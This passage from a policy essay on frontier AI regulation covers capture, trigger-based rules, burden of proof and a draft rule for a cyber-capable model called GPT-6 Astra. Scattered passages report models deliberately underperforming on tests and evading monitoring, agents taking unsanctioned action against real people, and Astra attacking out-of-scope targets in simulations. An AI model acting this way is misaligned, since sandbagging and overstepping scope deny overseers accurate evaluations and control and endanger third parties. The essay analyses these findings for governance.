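Later events count somewhat against capture. On 18 September, nine days after signing the bill, Newsom ordered faster implementation of both laws. In the same order, he raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies and developing a state-verified way to shut models down. A governor under the industry's control would be unlikely to raise these ideas so soon, but they are only possibilities, so this evidence is weak too. On balance, SB 813 shows signs of industry influence, particularly in the liability term,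 but they fall well short of proving capture. A single law could not prove it, because the definition requires a repeated pattern.

### Remedies

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent research funding, stricter transparency and ethics rules, better access for civil society, and procedural safeguards. Expertise would probably help most, because it lets officials check a company's claims themselves, but it is slow and expensive to build. Companies have offered a shortcut by funding technical staff in government. However, a former congressional staffer told the researchers that technical staff can make offices less likely to pursue the most extreme regulation. That could reflect better judgement or a subtle bias in the company's favour, and an office that accepted the staff would struggle to tell which.

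Independent funding needs a source that neither companies nor a few donors control. Public money is the obvious choice, but Carpenter warns that universities also depend on governments, which may not welcome research on their own mistakes. Funding from several governments, or grants awarded by outside scientists, would reduce this problem.

A ban on moving straight from government to industry would make it harder for a company to reward an official with a job. One expert told Wei and colleagues that few credible leaders on AI policy both lack ties to industry and would turn down an industry job after government. A long ban could therefore leave a regulator with too few qualified applicants. A one-year ban, with pay, for senior staff who worked on a particular company is a reasonable compromise.

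Carpenter also suggests a capture index, a standard set of warning signs for reviewing agencies' decisions. Officials tend to take more care when they know someone will review their work. But capture may be so rare that most warnings would be false. Suppose companies have captured 50 of 1,000 rules, and an index flags 40 of those and about 142 (15%) of the other 950. Only 22% of the flagged rules would be captured. A warning should therefore lead to an investigation, not to the repeal of the rule. Carpenter would like this work to go to inspectors general, who investigate US agencies from within, but fears they are already too busy.

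The cheapest remedy is for agencies to publish the answers to the four questions with every draft rule. When a company's unsupported cost estimate appears beside its name, the company has a reason to provide the supporting data, and critics can see which claim to challenge. If the data is confidential, the agency can have an independent expert examine it and publish the expert's opinion.

Documenting how a rule was drafted would not reveal a problem that never reached the draft. If companies have persuaded everyone that AI policy is about frontier models, even a complete record of a rule on frontier models will not show the options that nobody considered. Before drafting begins, officials can ask nurses, bank fraud teams, local governments and others who don't depend on AI companies or the companies' usual critics which problem they would deal with first.

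## Writing a decision that can be revised

A rule can go out of date within months, even if no company has captured it. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, had been on sale since September.

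An official can prepare for surprises like this by writing five things into the decision:

1. *The factual premises.* These are the claims that would change the decision if they turned out to be false. "Frontier AI poses serious risks" is useless as a premise because no finding could contradict it. "No openly available model can break into a hardened network" will probably become false one day, and testers can find out when.
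2. *The triggers.* A trigger is a finding, specified in advance, that changes what a rule requires.
3. *The decision-maker*, who rules on whether a finding meets a trigger.
4. *A review date*, preferably with an expiry date, since officials can easily skip a review.
5. *A default for missing evidence.*

Triggers can also help people who disagree about AI agree on a rule. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects none for a decade can both accept a restriction that starts only when a test gives a certain result.

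The trigger has to specify how many times to run the test. Suppose a restriction starts if a model completes a simulated attack in at least 3 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% would trigger the restriction only 62% of the time. If the rule instead required at least 8 successes in 40 attempts, that chance would rise to 94%, and a model with a true success rate of 10% would cause a false alarm only 4% of the time.

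A state testing institute is usually the best judge of whether a finding meets a trigger, because a developer has money at stake and a minister may have political reasons to ignore the finding. But institutes also make mistakes. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position in Zero Energy than AISI had intended. AISI also disclosed that in an earlier exercise, with seven models and 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Developers should therefore be able to appeal, but the trigger should stay in force during the appeal.

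Deadlines of a few weeks are realistic for a narrow question. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. A version without the system-level filters rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives 13 November as the date of the final report, four days before the model's release.

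The review date should depend on how fast the evidence changes. If cyber capabilities double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, they grow by a factor of 2.4 in six months and 5.9 in a year. An annual review would be too slow for a rule about hacking, though it might be fine for one about AI in schools.

### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | How easily officials can verify it | How a company could evade it | How fast it goes out of date |
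|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 operations | Fairly easily, from the size of the model and its training data | Train a smaller model on a larger one's answers | Quickly, as training methods improve |
| Measured capability | 8 successful attacks in 40 attempts | With difficulty; testers need access, time and skill | Use a weak harness or a small budget | Quickly, as tests become too easy |
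| Incidents | One confirmed break-in by an agent | Fairly easily with full logs, hardly at all without them | Avoid looking for incidents | Slowly, but the harm comes first |
| Company size | $500 million in yearly revenue | Easily, from audited accounts | Develop the model in a separate small firm | Slowly, until small firms catch up |

An official can estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and the number of tokens in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations to train. But developers can also improve results by letting a finished model work for longer, which adds nothing to the training total. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise legislators to allow for replacing the metric as well as updating the number.

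Capability is closest to what legislators worry about, but a low test score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because the model may be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Success is much harder to fake, provided testers rule out cheating. Capability triggers are therefore better suited to imposing restrictions than to lifting them.

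Incident triggers depend on knowing which model was involved. In late November a cyberattack disrupted the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools had enabled it. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the authorities had not determined who was responsible. Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Some of the increase may come from organisations looking harder for such attacks. Even if all of it is real, an official can't work out from the count which model to restrict.

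A rule can combine the four. Company size or compute can determine who has to submit models for testing, capability can determine the conditions on release, and incidents can reopen the decision.

### Thresholds that developers set and amend

Governments could save themselves this work by relying on the thresholds that developers already publish, but developers can change those thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company promised safety roadmaps and regular risk reports instead.

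Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe. It also said that tests often did not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards without government help.

These reasons are serious, but the argument about competitors supports a common threshold for all developers, which only governments can impose. The rewrite also shows why a voluntary threshold is a poor foundation for a law. Anthropic has now exempted close races, where the old pledge would have mattered most.

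California's SB 53 only partly solves this problem. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but they can change a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also leaves the company discretion. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it describes most of its thresholds for loss of control as exploratory. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk might no longer hold. A regulator should ask for that record, because it is close to a list of triggers for revising a decision.

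Developers' thresholds sometimes hold back a product. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and later scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A government that likes a company's threshold can copy the wording into its own rule, with the date. If the company later changes its policy, the rule stays the same until the government changes it.

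### Who should bear the burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, a developer can benefit from not testing it. Requiring the developer to prove that the model is safe may set a standard it can never meet, because no number of harmless runs rules out a harmful one.

Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuasion, and the two can fall on different parties. For frontier AI, the developer should have to produce the evidence, because it holds the logs and the unreleased model, while the government should have to show that a restriction is justified, because it is restricting people. This respects Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a state owes people a justification for limiting their freedom, without rewarding a company for its ignorance.

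Missing data should then count against whoever could have supplied them. If a developer withholds its records, officials can treat the trigger as met. If the state institute never runs its tests, the restriction should lapse, because otherwise a government could keep a rule in force by not testing. Sometimes nobody can supply the data. For example, no existing test can establish how a model that recognises tests will behave when it detects no sign of one. In such cases, officials have to compare the burden of a measure with the probability of harm, and should prefer measures that are easy to reverse.

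A university or a start-up can't produce as much evidence as OpenAI, so the duty to provide it should grow with the size of the developer and the capability of the model. A strict rule can also penalize companies for being honest. If a company's admission that it "cannot rule out" a danger automatically blocked a release, companies would stop making such admissions, or stop running the tests that lead to them. The admission should instead start a notice period and an outside test.

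Negative findings should also expire. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that year and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. CAISI then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI itself, and the combination worked about half the time.

### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI designated the model "Critical" on 1 September and began releasing it on 3 September. A government that waited for the designation would have had two days to act before the release began, compared with 27 days if it had responded to the August announcement.

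Suppose a government with the power to set conditions has to decide on 30 September whether to leave further releases to OpenAI. By then the ordinary version of Astra is on sale, and OpenAI limits the most advanced cyber functions to selected testers.

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, published its own results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) summarises a test that AISI published on 28 September.

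| Evidence | Who produced it | Who could check it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement that OpenAI could not rule out critical capability | OpenAI | Nobody without access to the model | Preparing conditions and arranging tests |
| New attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | OpenAI | The makers of the software, once they know the flaws | Astra can break into some well-defended systems |
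| A perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks | OpenAI | Anyone with the test and the same access | A gain in capability, though answers may have leaked into training |
| Attacks on current, off-the-shelf products | Irregular | Another evaluator with the same access | A large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, but no success at the hardest level |
| Refusal of 91.5% of requests designed to get round its limits | OpenAI | Outside testers | The model's refusals help, but need other safeguards behind them |
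| No attempts to attack decoy targets | OpenAI | AISI, if it had the test | Better behaviour in situations like the Hugging Face attack |
| The admission that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor | OpenAI | Embedded evaluators | Monitoring should not be the only safeguard |
| Unauthorised supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs | AISI | A second institute | The safeguards need to stay on |

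OpenAI produced six of the eight items. The admissions are more credible than the rest because they could have hurt its launch, although a "Critical" label also makes the product look powerful.

The designation is plausible but not certain. A model meets OpenAI's threshold if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. The published examples involve few systems, so whether Astra can attack "many" depends on OpenAI's judgement. Irregular's finding that Astra solved none of the hardest challenges also leaves room for doubt. But a government deciding on conditions needs to know only whether Astra could cause serious harm, not whether it meets OpenAI's definition. The browser attack alone is good evidence that it could cause such harm.

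The two tests of unauthorised behaviour seem to contradict each other. Astra never attacked OpenAI's decoys, but in AISI's simulation it completed attacks on out-of-scope software projects in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have learned to behave well only in situations like the Hugging Face attack. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. (It changed the card on three days in September, so an official who cites such a document should record the version.)

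AISI's figure may also overstate the danger. Astra may have noticed that the targets were simulated. It often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Astra still occasionally attacked after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit. The test ran without the filters that OpenAI uses in public versions, so it supports keeping those filters on but doesn't show how often the public version would attack anyone.

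### Four options

Taking no action costs the government nothing but leaves it dependent on OpenAI's continued caution. A reporting duty costs little and produces evidence, though it prevents little harm by itself. Staged access would limit the advanced cyber functions to customers who have passed checks. A temporary hold would take the whole model off the market.

The figures below are invented to show how to compare the options. Suppose a serious attack involving the model would cost $20 billion, and the government is planning for the next six months. The last column applies the action threshold to the extra cost and extra benefit of each step up.

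| Option | Cost | Share of the harm it averts | Better than the previous option if the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | None | None | |
| Reporting duty | $10 million | 5% | 1% |
| Staged access with reporting | $150 million | 40% | 2% |
| Six-month hold | $1.5 billion | 50% | 67.5% |

On these figures, staged access is the best choice for any probability between 2% and 67.5%, so officials who disagree widely about the danger could still agree on it. A hold averts only slightly more harm than staged access because attackers have other models and an agent can also escape during the developer's internal testing. A hold would also take the model away from defenders who use it to find flaws in their own systems. Staged access hinders defenders too, though less, and OpenAI warned that its safeguards could slow or stop legitimate security work.

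### A draft rule

1. *Premises.* On 30 September 2026, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in some well-defended systems without human guidance. No openly available model can do the same. With its safeguards off, Astra sometimes attacks targets outside its task.
2. *Scope.* The rule covers Astra and any later model, from any developer, for which the developer or the state testing institute cannot rule out the same capability. The developer must tell the institute within 48 hours of reaching that conclusion, and give it access at least 30 days before release.
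3. *Access.* Developers may offer advanced cyber functions only to customers whose identity and defensive purpose they have checked. Everyone else gets a version with the safeguards on.
4. *Reports.* Developers must report any unauthorised entry into an outside system within 72 hours of discovering it, and keep their agents' logs for a year.
5. *Tightening trigger.* The developer must suspend the model for 60 days, which the government can extend to six months, if either of two things happens. One is that testers get the public version to complete an attack on the institute's reference network in at least 8 of 40 registered attempts. The other is that the institute confirms that the public version entered an outside system without permission.
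6. *Loosening trigger.* The access condition ends when an open-weight model matches Astra on the same network with the same budget.
7. *Decision-maker.* The institute's director decides within ten working days whether a finding meets a trigger, and publishes the reasons. A developer can appeal to an independent panel, but the trigger stays in force during the appeal.
8. *Missing evidence.* If a developer withholds access or records for 14 days, the director treats the tightening trigger as met. If the institute has not tested the model by the review date, the access condition lapses and only the reporting duty remains.
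9. *Review.* The government reviews the rule by 15 December 2026. The rule expires on 31 March 2027 unless the government renews it with an updated set of premises.

The dates are based on AISI's finding that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open model would match Astra between early January and early April 2027. The review comes just before that period, and the rule expires near its end.

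### Which finding would reverse it

Later events provide a test of the draft. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and rated it Critical too, so clause 2 would have covered it. The company also tightened its default limits so much that the new model was less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The access condition might therefore have changed little for OpenAI. It would matter more for a less careful developer, or if OpenAI relaxed its policy under competition, as Anthropic did.

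The Zero Energy result wouldn't meet the trigger for tightening the rule. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 completed runs, at a median cost of $429. With so few runs, its true success rate could still be as low as about 72%. AISI had switched off the safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The test confirms a premise the rule already relies on. It should raise the government's estimate of the probability of harm, but staged access would remain the best option unless that estimate went above 67.5%. The government should still follow the NCSC's advice to fix vulnerabilities within hours and take unprotected old systems offline.

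The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions would not meet the trigger either unless investigators traced it to the public version of a covered model. The duty to keep logs would make the attack easier to trace.

The decision would reverse if outside testers achieved the same break-in with the safeguards on, getting the public version of Astra through the network in 8 of 40 attempts. Checking customers would then no longer keep the advanced functions from attackers. If staged access averted only 10% of the harm instead of 40%, a hold would become the better choice at any probability of danger above about 17%. An official who put that probability at 25% would have been right to choose staged access in September but would now have to suspend the model. An open-weight model that matched Astra would shift the decision the other way, toward fewer restrictions, because attackers could download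 that model and the restrictions on Astra would mostly burden defenders.
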